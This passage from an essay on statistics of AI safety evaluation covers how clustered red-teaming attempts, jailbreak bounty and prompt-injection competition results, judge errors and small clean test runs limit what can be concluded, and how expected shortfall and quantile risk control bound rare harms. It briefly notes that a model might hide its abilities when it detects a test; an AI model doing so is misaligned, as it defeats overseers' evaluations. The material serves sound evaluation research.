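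Serious failures would be too rare for precise comparisons even if every attempt counted as an independent observation, as the intervals below assume. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards provides.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
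|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Last system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last. But if both had the same true rate, a result at least this favourable to the last system would occur about 15% of the time.

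### How much information clustered attempts hold

Suppose that 15 testers make 20 attempts each and a grader gives every answer a harm score. Intervals for quantiles depend on how many of these 300 scores fall below a given threshold.

Let v be the variance of one record, and ρ the correlation between two records from the same tester. The sum of one tester's m records has variance

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

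because it contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv each. Independent records would have a total variance of only mv. If the testers work separately, their variances add up, so the factor in brackets applies to the whole sample. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of attempts by it gives the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.2, this is

300 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 300 / 4.8 = 62.5.

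The 300 attempts therefore carry about as much information as 63 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the clustering would report intervals too narrow by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2. A nominal 95% interval for the median would then contain the true median only about 63% of the time.

Further attempts by the same people hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of testers divided by ρ, which is 75 here. With the same correlation, the 300,000 chats in the public challenge would be worth about 1,700 independent ones. Spreading the attempts over more people is much more effective:

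| Testers | Attempts each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 63 |
| 30 | 10 | 107 |
| 60 | 5 | 167 |
| 150 | 2 | 250 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 |

If recruiting one tester costs as much as c attempts, the best number of attempts per tester for a fixed budget is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). With c = 25 and ρ = 0.2, that is 10 attempts.

The effective sample size is even smaller when testers make unequal numbers of attempts. If one of the 15 testers made 160 of the 300 attempts and the others made 10 each, it would be only 16, because m in the formula is then the average group size weighted by attempts, which rises from 20 to 90.

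*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from the research group of the security firm APIsec, applies the design effect to AI evaluations, but Kaur warns that it is only a rough guide when no attempt succeeds. The formula concerns variances, while the chance of seeing no successes depends on how success rates differ between testers. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group of attempts has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

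For the 15 testers, with an average success rate of 1% and ρ = 0.2, this model gives a 32% chance that all 300 attempts fail, compared with 5% for independent attempts. The 95% upper limit on the success rate after a clean run is 2.6% instead of 1.0%. The analyst can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every record is the same, so the correlation must come from other data or an assumption.

Published results rarely allow such corrections. Kaur cites a 2023 Anthropic report in which a model gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five answers per prompt, and the report omits how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per answer. In a preliminary review of nine public reports by AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with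 an exact numerator and denominator, and no information on how the results were correlated.

### Testers search for the worst case

The design effect treats a tester's attempts as interchangeable, but testers learn from each reply. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each guided by the last, has run only one trial. To repeat the trial, someone else must start without knowing what the first tester found.

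The public challenge shows signs of such learning. Four people passed all eight levels, all in the last two of the seven days. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any day, the probability of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. A prize announced on the third day may explain part of the pattern, but the attempts don't resemble draws from one fixed distribution.

Prizes encourage this kind of search. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in March and April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800, which rewarded both the number and the speed of successful attacks. According to the paper, one model's late entry may have inflated its measured attack success rate, because testers had already practised on the other models.

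Testers may also choose which attempts to submit for grading. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants held 271,588 chats with AI agents. After seeing the agents' responses, participants submitted 67,634 of these chats for judging, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all chats. The 12.8% is too high for a typical attempt because participants presumably submitted the promising ones. The 3.2% may be too low because some unsubmitted chats may have succeeded.

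A quantile of red-teaming scores describes what particular people found with a particular amount of effort. It probably overstates harm in ordinary use, where few people are trying to cause any, but it isn't an upper bound on what determined attackers could achieve. In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak for the two-stage system that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

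The test conditions matter too. Anthropic points out that its public challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told testers whether an answer was detailed enough, and because the company left the safeguards unchanged all week instead of responding to successful attacks.

### Better samples for the same money

An analyst can allow for clustering with a bootstrap that resamples whole testers, keeping all the attempts of each, but the resulting intervals can still be too narrow. Sharma and colleagues used a bootstrap over people to estimate the hours that testers had worked. They counted the blocks of time in which each tester was active, and chose the block length that best matched the hours reported by 69 testers in a survey. They then checked the bootstrap on 1,000 random splits of the survey, estimating from 45 people and testing on the other 24. The interval had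 to run from the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap results to contain the true total 90% of the time, so a standard 90% interval would have been far too narrow. There is even less reason to trust a standard 90% interval when there are only 15 testers.

A simpler solution is to give each tester one score, such as the most harmful answer obtained in a fixed number of hours. The exact intervals then apply, with the number of testers as the sample size. For 15 testers, the 4th and 12th smallest scores enclose the median with 96.5% confidence. The largest score is a 95% upper bound on Q(0.8) but not on Q(0.9).

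Sharma and colleagues report a score of this type. When they required answers as detailed as those from a model without safeguards, no tester got answers to more than six of the ten questions, even counting all of that tester's reports together. If the 183 active testers were independent, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.7% of similar testers would get more than six. This assumes that no tester did better without reporting it. The bound also applies only to testers who put in similar effort. Active testers averaged about 26 hours each, while Cunningham and colleagues describe one attack that took 100 hours to find.

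In the public challenge, 4 of the 339 testers passed all eight levels. That is 1.2%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.3% to 3.0%. But 339 is also the number who passed the first level, so it seems to leave out people who tried that level and failed. The share among everyone who tried was probably lower.

The choice of scenarios needs as much care as the choice of testers. In the invited programme, only four reports answered the hardest question in enough detail, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Ten hand-picked questions can't represent all harmful requests, however many people attempt them. Organisers could draw scenarios at random from a defined list and assign a few to each tester. The results would then apply to the whole list, although attempts at the same scenario would still be correlated.

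When severity is graded, quantiles are more informative than a record of successes and failures. Sharma and colleagues' grader counted how many key points each answer contained and compared the total with that from a model without safeguards. They mainly reported whether answers passed a threshold, but the scores could also be used to estimate a median or an upper quantile.

Graded scores also contain errors. Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers used the right terms but gave little usable help. In the public challenge, a rerun of the automatic grader would have changed 0.26% of its results. That share is smaller than the 1% of scores above Q(0.99) but larger than the 0.1% above Q(0.999).

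### What a clean result proves

Many safety tests use a fixed list of prompts instead of human testers, and developers hope that none will produce a harmful answer. Kaur calls it "false certification" when a harmful model passes such a test by luck. If the n prompts are independent and each has probability p of producing harm, the probability of false certification is (1 − p)^n. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts bring this probability just below 5%.

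Wilks's rule requires the same number of draws for Q(0.99), because both methods fail only when none of the draws falls in the worst 1%. But Wilks's rule gives a bound even when some answers are harmful, while certification requires that none are.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should change someone's beliefs. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of a clean run at harm rate p with its probability at half that rate:

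[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a clean run of all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 43% chance. At a harm rate of 1%, the same run gives a ratio of 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls to 7%.

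These figures depend on comparing against half the rate. Comparing against a model that never causes harm instead would lower the ratio at 0.1% from 0.77 to 0.59, which is still weak evidence. The table shows how many independent prompts Kaur's standards require.

| Standard for a clean run | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
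| Odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The hundredfold standard would suit a regulator who starts out undecided and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. That conclusion is sound for independent prompts, and the shortage is worse when prompts are clustered.

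A procedure that separates safe from unsafe models well needs far fewer trials. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%.

A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough on its own. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective procedure.

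Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations, and measuring them would be expensive. Suppose the procedure succeeded in all ten independent campaigns against a model known to be unsafe and in none of ten against a safe one. The one-sided 95% confidence limits would put its success rate at 74% or more against the unsafe model and 26% or less against the safe one. After those 20 campaigns, one failure against a new model would justify only about a threefold reduction in the odds that it is unsafe. The approach therefore saves trials mainly when developers can reuse the same procedure on many models. It also assumes that the new model doesn't hide its abilities when it detects a test.

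Even a long run of tests without a failure covers only the kinds of prompts tested. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and a comparable set were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 questions from real users. Kaur notes that those questions represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

### When attack success rates can be compared

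Developers often use the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves, to argue that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for such comparisons in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The underlying quantities must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and the measured rates must be valid estimates of those quantities. Increasing the sample size does not help meet either condition.

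Their main example of incoherence is a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the second had only one answer per request. If one answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent answers will be harmful with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Much of the gap could therefore come from the number of answers.

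When requests can be tried repeatedly, the distribution of risk across them also matters. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that a single sampled output from the model shows a given behaviour. Suppose one model has an elicitation probability of 20% on every request, while another has 100% on a fifth of the requests and 0% on the rest. Both have a success rate of 20% with one try. With 49 tries, the first model's rate is almost 100% and the second's is still 20%. Quantiles of the elicitation probabilities would reveal this difference, but the average single-try success rate does not.

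Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in an experiment with 100 requests. For most of the model settings they tested, the one-try success rate stayed near 20%, but the success rate over 49 tries varied considerably.

Validity can fail because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

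(share of successes detected) × a + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For one model, the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. For the other, it detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

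Judge errors can reverse the ranking of two models. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for one Claude model and 40% for another, while an AI judge gave 64% and 36%. Judge errors matter most for rare harms. If the true rate is 0.1% and a judge detects 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten flagged answers are harmless.

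The requests may also be a poor measure of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly prohibited requests about political activities from one published test. They judged that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be acceptable. They recommend defining what counts as success before the test, checking that the requests meet that definition, and reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

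These conditions apply equally to medians and tail quantiles. They are another reason to doubt the comparison of Cunningham and colleagues' four systems. Between the second and third systems, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize and gave testers sample questions with scoring guides. The rates may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. A fairer comparison would use the same questions and prizes for every system and assign testers to systems at random.

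## Do quantile summaries measure tail risk?

The median, the IQR and Bowley skewness do not measure tail risk. Together they carry the same information as the three quartiles, so they do not depend on how large the losses above Q(0.75) are. In the lognormal distribution underlying the 30 losses, the worst quarter of losses accounts for 91% of the expected harm.

The true quartiles (in thousands of dollars) are 26, 100 and 385. A quarter of losses are at least 385, another quarter at least 100 and another at least 26, so the mean must be at least (385 + 100 + 26)/4 ≈ 128. The quartiles are consistent with any mean above that.

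The central measures can also rank two distributions wrongly by tail risk. The table compares the same lognormal with a Pareto that has a tail index of 1 and is rescaled to the same median.

| | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 100 |
| IQR | 359 | 133 |
| Bowley skewness | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Q(0.95) | 2,680 | 1,000 |
| Q(0.99) | 10,500 | 5,000 |
| Q(0.999) | 48,300 | 50,000 |
| Q(0.9999) | 170,000 | 500,000 |
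| Mean | 739 | infinite |

The lognormal is more spread out and more skewed than the Pareto, and its Q(0.99) is higher, but its mean is finite while the Pareto's is infinite. The Pareto is worse only for losses that occur in about one in a thousand incidents or fewer, so someone who faces a hundred incidents will probably lose more under the lognormal.

### What wider ranges add

Kelly's skewness replaces the quartiles in Bowley's formula with Q(0.1) and Q(0.9), so it is unaffected by the size of the worst tenth of losses, rather than the worst quarter as in Bowley's. It is 0.86 for the lognormal and 0.80 for the Pareto, which is still the wrong order.

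Using more extreme quantiles helps very little. For a Pareto with index 1, the skewness based on Q(p) and Q(1 − p) is exactly 1 − 2p. At p = 0.01 this is 0.980, compared with 0.981 for the lognormal. The Pareto correctly gets the higher value only when p is below about 0.008, where both values are too close to the maximum of 1 to distinguish with a realistic sample.

Tail-weight ratios have no such maximum. Staudte's version, which compares the middle 80% with the middle third, is about 6.6 for the lognormal and 5.9 for the Pareto. A ratio that looks only at the harmful side and reaches further does better:

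[Q(0.99) − Q(0.5)] / [Q(0.75) − Q(0.5)].

This measure is 36 for the lognormal and 49 for the Pareto, so it is correctly higher for the heavier tail. But it describes the shape of the distribution rather than the amount of harm, since doubling every loss leaves it unchanged. It also depends on Q(0.99), and a distribution-free upper bound on that quantile requires at least 299 observations.

### Tail quantiles and expected shortfall

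A tail quantile such as Q(0.95) is the size a loss must reach to rank among the worst 5%. Expected shortfall at the 95% level is the average loss within that worst 5%. For the lognormal, Q(0.95) is about $2.7 million and expected shortfall is about $9.4 million.

A tail quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Suppose an AI system causes no loss in 96% of years and a loss of L in the other 4%. Q(0.95) is zero whether L is $1 million or $1 billion. Expected shortfall, the mean loss in the worst 5% of years, is 0.04 × L/0.05 = 0.8L, which is $800,000 in the first case and $800 million in the second. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer expected shortfall for this reason. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, also conclude that a tail quantile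 doesn't describe the tail in detail.

Tail quantiles can also make diversification look harmful. A company that depends on one AI provider might face a 4% chance each year of a failure that costs $100,000. If it splits its work between two providers that fail independently, each with a 4% chance of costing it $50,000, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. The 95th percentile of its annual loss therefore rises from $0 to $50,000, even though its chance of losing $100,000 falls from 4% to 0.16%.

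| | One provider | Two providers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Chance of losing $100,000 | 4% | 0.16% |
| Q(0.95) | 0 | $50,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $80,000 | $51,600 |

Q(0.95) rises because the chance of some loss now exceeds 5%, although the chance of the full loss has fallen by a factor of 25. Expected shortfall falls, as it should.

Expected shortfall never penalises diversification in this way. It is the largest average loss over any set of outcomes with a total probability of 5%. Over the worst 5% of outcomes for the sum of two losses, X + Y, the average of X is therefore at most X's expected shortfall, and the same holds for Y. Adding the two averages shows that the expected shortfall of the sum is at most the sum of the two expected shortfalls.

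This argument requires finite means. If X and Y are independent Pareto losses with tail index 1 and a minimum of 1, the average of the two exceeds any x above 1 with probability

1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²),

while X alone exceeds it with probability 1/x. Splitting a risk with such a heavy tail really does make large losses more likely, so a tail quantile that rises is correct here.

The definition also matters when outcomes tie. A common formula takes the average of all losses at or above Q(0.95). With one provider, Q(0.95) is zero, so that average includes every year and equals $4,000 instead of $80,000. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, use this formula and call the measure coherent, a term for risk measures that never penalise diversification and meet some other conditions. That is true only if no outcomes tie at Q(0.95). Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY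 or Not*, use a version that handles ties correctly:

expected shortfall = the minimum over h of h + E[max(X − h, 0)]/0.05.

### Why expected shortfall has no distribution-free upper bound

Expected shortfall, like the mean, has no distribution-free upper bound, because a sample can easily miss the catastrophes that determine it. Suppose that one incident in 10,000 is a catastrophe causing a loss of L. Expected shortfall over the worst 5% of incidents is then at least 0.0001 × L/0.05 = L/500. But a sample of 1,000 incidents contains no catastrophe with probability 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90, and if L is large enough, nearly every finite bound calculated from such samples is too low. The bound then fails in about 90% of samples, while a 95% bound may fail in at most 5%.

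More data cannot give a finite upper bound on expected shortfall without further assumptions, because for any sample size we can choose a rarer and larger catastrophe. Such a bound needs either a cap on the losses or an assumed shape for the tail, as in extreme value methods. Tail quantiles can be bounded without these assumptions. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.0001 can raise Q(0.95) only to about the old Q(0.9501), however large the loss, and 59 observations are enough for an upper bound on Q(0.95) with 95% confidence.

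### Confidence bands for the whole distribution

If losses have a known cap, an analyst can bound expected shortfall with a confidence band, which limits every quantile at once. The best-known band comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of a sample of n that is at most x. In its one-sided form, the inequality states that

P(Fₙ(x) − F(x) > ε for some x) ≤ e^(−2nε²),

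provided that the right-hand side is at most one half. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of

ε = √(ln 20 / 2n).

If the true distribution function is nowhere more than ε below the sample's, then Q(u) is at most the sample quantile at u + ε, for every u up to 1 − ε. With 300 observations, the margin ε at 95% confidence is √(2.996/600) = 0.071. This gives an upper bound on quantiles up to Q(0.929) but not on Q(0.95), because 0.95 + 0.071 is more than 1. Chen and colleagues give the two-sided version, which has a margin of 0.078 at this sample size.

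The band's margin first falls to 0.05 at 600 observations, about ten times the 59 that the exact bound for Q(0.95) alone requires. With 600 observations, the band's upper bound on Q(0.95) is the largest observation, which is typically about $44 million for the lognormal. The exact method can use the 580th smallest, which is typically about $3.8 million and much closer to the true value of $2.7 million.

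With a band, the analyst can choose a measure after looking at the data and can report several measures with one guarantee. The exact bound covers only a quantile chosen in advance.

The DKW band is wider than necessary, especially in the tail, because it has the same margin everywhere. The share of a sample that falls below Q(u) has a standard deviation of √(u(1 − u)/n), which is less than half as large at Q(0.95) as at the median. Berk-Jones bands account for this, so they are narrower near the ends of the distribution.

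If no loss can exceed $100 million, a band bounds expected shortfall by assigning that cap to every quantile it can't otherwise limit. With 600 observations or fewer, the DKW band can't limit any quantile above Q(0.95), so the bound on expected shortfall is the cap itself. With 10,000 observations the margin is 0.012, so the band still assigns the cap to about a quarter of the worst 5% of losses. For the lognormal, this gives a bound of about $33 million, while the true value with the cap applied is about $8.9 million.

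### From bands to quantile risk control

Many measures are weighted averages of quantiles:

R = ∫ w(u) × Q(u) du, from u = 0 to u = 1.

The risk measure R is a weighted average of the quantiles Q(u), with weights w(u) that cannot be negative and must average to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and weights of 20 above u = 0.95 and 0 elsewhere give expected shortfall. Replacing Q(u) with its upper limit from a confidence band gives an upper limit for R. Snell and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as quantile risk control, and *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applied it to choosing prompts for language models.

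In one example, a company wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of a chatbot's answers will have a toxicity score below 0.05. It combines five instructions with five sample conversations to make 25 possible prompts. It tests each prompt on a representative set of user queries, keeps the prompts whose upper bound on toxicity is low enough, and picks the one with the most helpful answers. The method also works for expected shortfall, because toxicity scores have a maximum.

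Under the rules above, testing a single prompt takes 39 queries with the exact quantile method and 267 with the DKW band. If the guarantee must cover all 25 prompts, the company can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which raises the numbers to 80 and 553 per prompt. At these minimum sizes, a single answer that scores 0.05 or more disqualifies a prompt. Zollo and colleagues applied the framework to open models with up to 40 billion parameters, on chat, code generation and summaries of patients' questions.

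Chen and colleagues replaced the band with a large-sample formula. They address the problem that human toxicity ratings are expensive, while cheap automatic scores may not match them. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, and the method discards those whose automatic score is above a cut-off. People rate the answers to a calibration set of prompts, and the loss for each prompt is the worst rating among the answers that remain. Raising the cut-off can only add answers, so the loss never falls. The method chooses the highest cut-off for which the upper confidence limit for expected shortfall is acceptable at that cut-off and at every lower one. If every answer is discarded, the model declines to reply.

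The estimate of expected shortfall among the worst 10% is the average of the worst tenth of the sample. To get its standard error, the analyst raises every loss below the sample's Q(0.9) to that value, takes the standard deviation of the resulting sample, and divides by 0.1 × √n.

The theory assumes a maximum value, which is reasonable for ratings but not for incident losses. For the 30 losses, the estimate is 3,770 and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 7,130, which is above the true value of 5,640. But if the largest loss had been 2,680 instead of 7,050, the estimate would be 2,320 and the limit only 3,550. About a fifth of samples of 30 contain no loss above 2,680. Like a confidence interval for the mean, the limit is lowest when the sample doesn't include the worst losses.

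Chen and colleagues prove their guarantee only as the number of prompts grows without limit, although they describe it as a finite-sample guarantee. Later tests of the method found that the difference shows up in practice.

### Occupancy-based control

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method with a finite-sample guarantee and much tighter bounds than the older bands. The method uses n calibration losses to predict the risk on m future ones. Sorting the calibration losses divides the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If all the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every possible sequence of bin counts for the m future losses is equally likely.

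For example, two calibration losses make three bins, and two future losses can fall into them in six ways, three with both losses in the same bin and three with them in different bins. Each way has probability 1/6, whatever the distribution, because all orderings of the combined losses are equally likely.

For each arrangement, the method sets every future loss to the top of its bin and calculates the risk. The 90% upper bound is the value that the risk stays at or below in 90% of the arrangements. When there are too many arrangements to list, a computer draws them at random. The top bin ends at the largest possible loss, so the method still needs a cap on losses to bound expected shortfall.

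Shi and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks: finding polyps in medical images, naming the objects in photographs and recognising emotions in Reddit comments. The loss was the share of correct labels, or of polyp pixels, that a model missed. Each trial used 200 calibration cases and 500 test cases. They aimed for 90% confidence that the average loss in the worst fifth of test cases would be at most 0.4. The table shows the results of 1,000 trials on the photographs.

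| Method | Trials that met the target | Average distance from the target | Labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-statistic band | 100% | 0.339 | 7.6 |
| Berk-Jones band | 100% | 0.325 | 6.8 |
| Large-sample formula (Chen and colleagues) | 84% | not reported | not reported |
| Occupancy method | 96% | 0.082 | 3.3 |

The older bands kept the actual risk below 0.1 when 0.4 was acceptable, which required the model to list about twice as many labels per photograph. The large-sample formula met the target in only 84% of trials on all three tasks, even with 40 calibration cases in the worst fifth. The occupancy method met it in 92% to 96% of trials.

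Much of the difference comes from how the two methods treat the largest possible loss. With 200 observations, a one-sided 90% DKW band has a margin of 0.076, so it assigns the maximum loss of 1 to 38% of the worst fifth. That alone adds 0.38 to the bound, almost the whole allowance of 0.4. Under the occupancy method, on average only 2.5 of the 500 future losses exceed the largest calibration loss, and the probability that seven or more do is only 9%.

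The occupancy bound applies to a test set of a given size and extends to the whole population only as the test set becomes very large. A variant of the method drops the 90% confidence requirement and limits only the average risk over many trials. With the same target of 0.4, its average risk was between 0.379 and 0.387 on the three tasks. Both versions assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in use.

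A single bound for all cases may also hide which cases are dangerous. *Locus* (Barreto, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate upper loss limit for each input and tests the method on 13 regression benchmarks. Calibration ensures that, averaged over all inputs, the loss stays within its limit at least 95% of the time. If a user accepts only predictions whose limit is below some tolerance, at most 5% of all cases will be both accepted and worse than the tolerance. Because that 5% is a share of all cases, up to half of the accepted cases could exceed the tolerance if the user accepts only a tenth of the total, though Barreto and colleagues expect the share of accepted cases that do so to be close to 5% or lower in large samples.

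### Does ranking by the tail change the order of models?

In the SHARP study, Abhishek and colleagues gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. Three AI judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. For each answer, the study combined the four harm scores h, which run from 0 to 1, into a total risk of

L = −Σ ln(1 − h).

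The table gives each model's mean L and expected shortfall (the average of L over the worst 5% of prompts), with bootstrap 95% intervals.

| Model | Mean | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) | 1.69 (1.31 to 2.00) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.52) | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 (0.40 to 0.52) | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 (0.49 to 0.63) | 3.87 (3.48 to 4.27) |
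| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 (0.51 to 0.67) | 3.90 (3.34 to 4.67) |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 (0.67 to 0.83) | 4.52 (4.07 to 4.94) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 (1.11 to 1.31) | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 (1.19 to 1.41) | 5.73 (5.11 to 6.49) |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 (1.20 to 1.45) | 5.99 (5.28 to 6.88) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 (1.82 to 2.12) | 7.93 (6.65 to 9.33) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 (2.00 to 2.31) | 8.40 (6.89 to 10.17) |

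Ranking by expected shortfall instead of the mean swaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and leaves the other nine models in place. Abhishek and colleagues present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as a case where considering the tail changes a decision, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures in their results.

The table also contradicts their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Wherever one model's expected shortfall is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times the other's. The largest mean is about 14 times the smallest, while the largest expected shortfall is 5 times the smallest.

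The two rankings agree partly because the mean includes the tail. The worst 5% of prompts contribute 54% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Llama 3.1 405B. The tail estimates use only about 45 prompts per model, so their intervals are wider in relative terms. For Llama 3.1 405B, the interval extends about 20% on each side for expected shortfall and 7% for the mean. Expected shortfall separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models, while a rank test on all the prompts separated 48.

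The choice of judges had more effect than the choice between the mean and the tail. Leaving out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed the order of three pairs of models. Both judges were also among the models tested.

The scale of the scores can also change the ranking. Abhishek and colleagues treat their scores as reliable only for ordering answers, but expected shortfall averages the scores, so it depends on the distances between them. When they also calculated it on a 0-to-1 scale that puts the answers in the same order, expected shortfall was 0.971 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.967 for Qwen3, which reversed the two models' ranking. A tail quantile would rank them the same way on both scales, which is an advantage when scores have no natural unit.

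Nitsure and colleagues report a larger change. They combined eight automatic quality measures for 5,000 samples and compared models by their average score in the worst fraction p of cases, for every p. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by this method but sixth by mean win rate, a common benchmark summary based on how often a model beats others.

This is good evidence against win rates, which ignore how much a model loses by, but not against means. Flan-T5 also came close to last in the quantile comparison. When p = 1, the average over the worst fraction is the overall mean, so a model that is better at every p also has a better mean. The mean and the tail can rank two models differently only when neither model is better at every p.

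### When the tail holds too few cases

Tail measures may be more useful for setting limits than for ranking. Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding every model whose expected shortfall is above a tolerance. With a tolerance of 4, five of the 11 models pass on their estimates, but only two pass if the upper end of the confidence interval must also be below 4.

Chatrath and colleagues include the stricter rule as an optional tail-risk test in READY, a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use and how much of its work people should review. The organisation must define the loss, the tail level and the tolerance before seeing the results. The agent passes only if a one-sided upper confidence limit for expected shortfall is within the tolerance. The limit is calculated by bootstrap from cases held back for this test, and cases about the same patient or customer are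 resampled together.

READY also requires organisations to report how many observations the tail estimate rests on. If there are too few for a sufficiently precise limit, the result is "insufficient evidence", and the organisation may not relax the tolerance to pass. This rule is sensible because a small test with no disasters is otherwise easy to mistake for proof of safety. But Chatrath and colleagues set no minimum number of tail cases, so organisations must choose their own.

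Their case study tested 16 agents on 750 audits of medical records and held back 375 of the audits. It judged agents by success rate, not tail risk, but it shows the same principle. With some of its work going to human reviewers, GLM-5.2 had an estimated success rate of 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but it did not qualify because the lower confidence limit was 72.5%. For tail risk, about 19 of the 375 cases would fall in the worst 5% and only four in the worst 1%.

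A bootstrap interval can be narrow even when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose an agent has a 0.2% chance per case of an error that costs $10 million. This adds about $400,000 to expected shortfall at the 95% level, yet there is a 47% chance (0.998^375) that 375 cases contain no such error. The bootstrap resamples only observed losses, so in those samples the interval may be narrow and its upper limit too low, even though the worst 5% contains 19 cases. An organisation that wants a guarantee must therefore justify a cap on the loss per case or use a tail quantile instead. With 375 cases, the largest loss is a valid 95% upper confidence bound on Q(0.99), but it does not limit how large losses beyond that quantile could be.

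## Can harm beyond the largest observation be forecast?

Analysts can forecast harm beyond the largest observation, but only by assuming something about the shape of the tail. Without such an assumption, 30 losses give no valid upper bound even on Q(0.95). The usual assumptions come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Researchers also use it to forecast how a language model will respond to the riskiest of many thousands of queries.

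### Extreme value theory

If we draw many large samples from the same distribution and record the maximum of each, the rescaled maxima approximately follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Pareto-like tails lead to the first type. Exponential, normal and lognormal tails lead to the second, the Gumbel distribution. Many distributions with an upper limit lead to the third.

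Under the same conditions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

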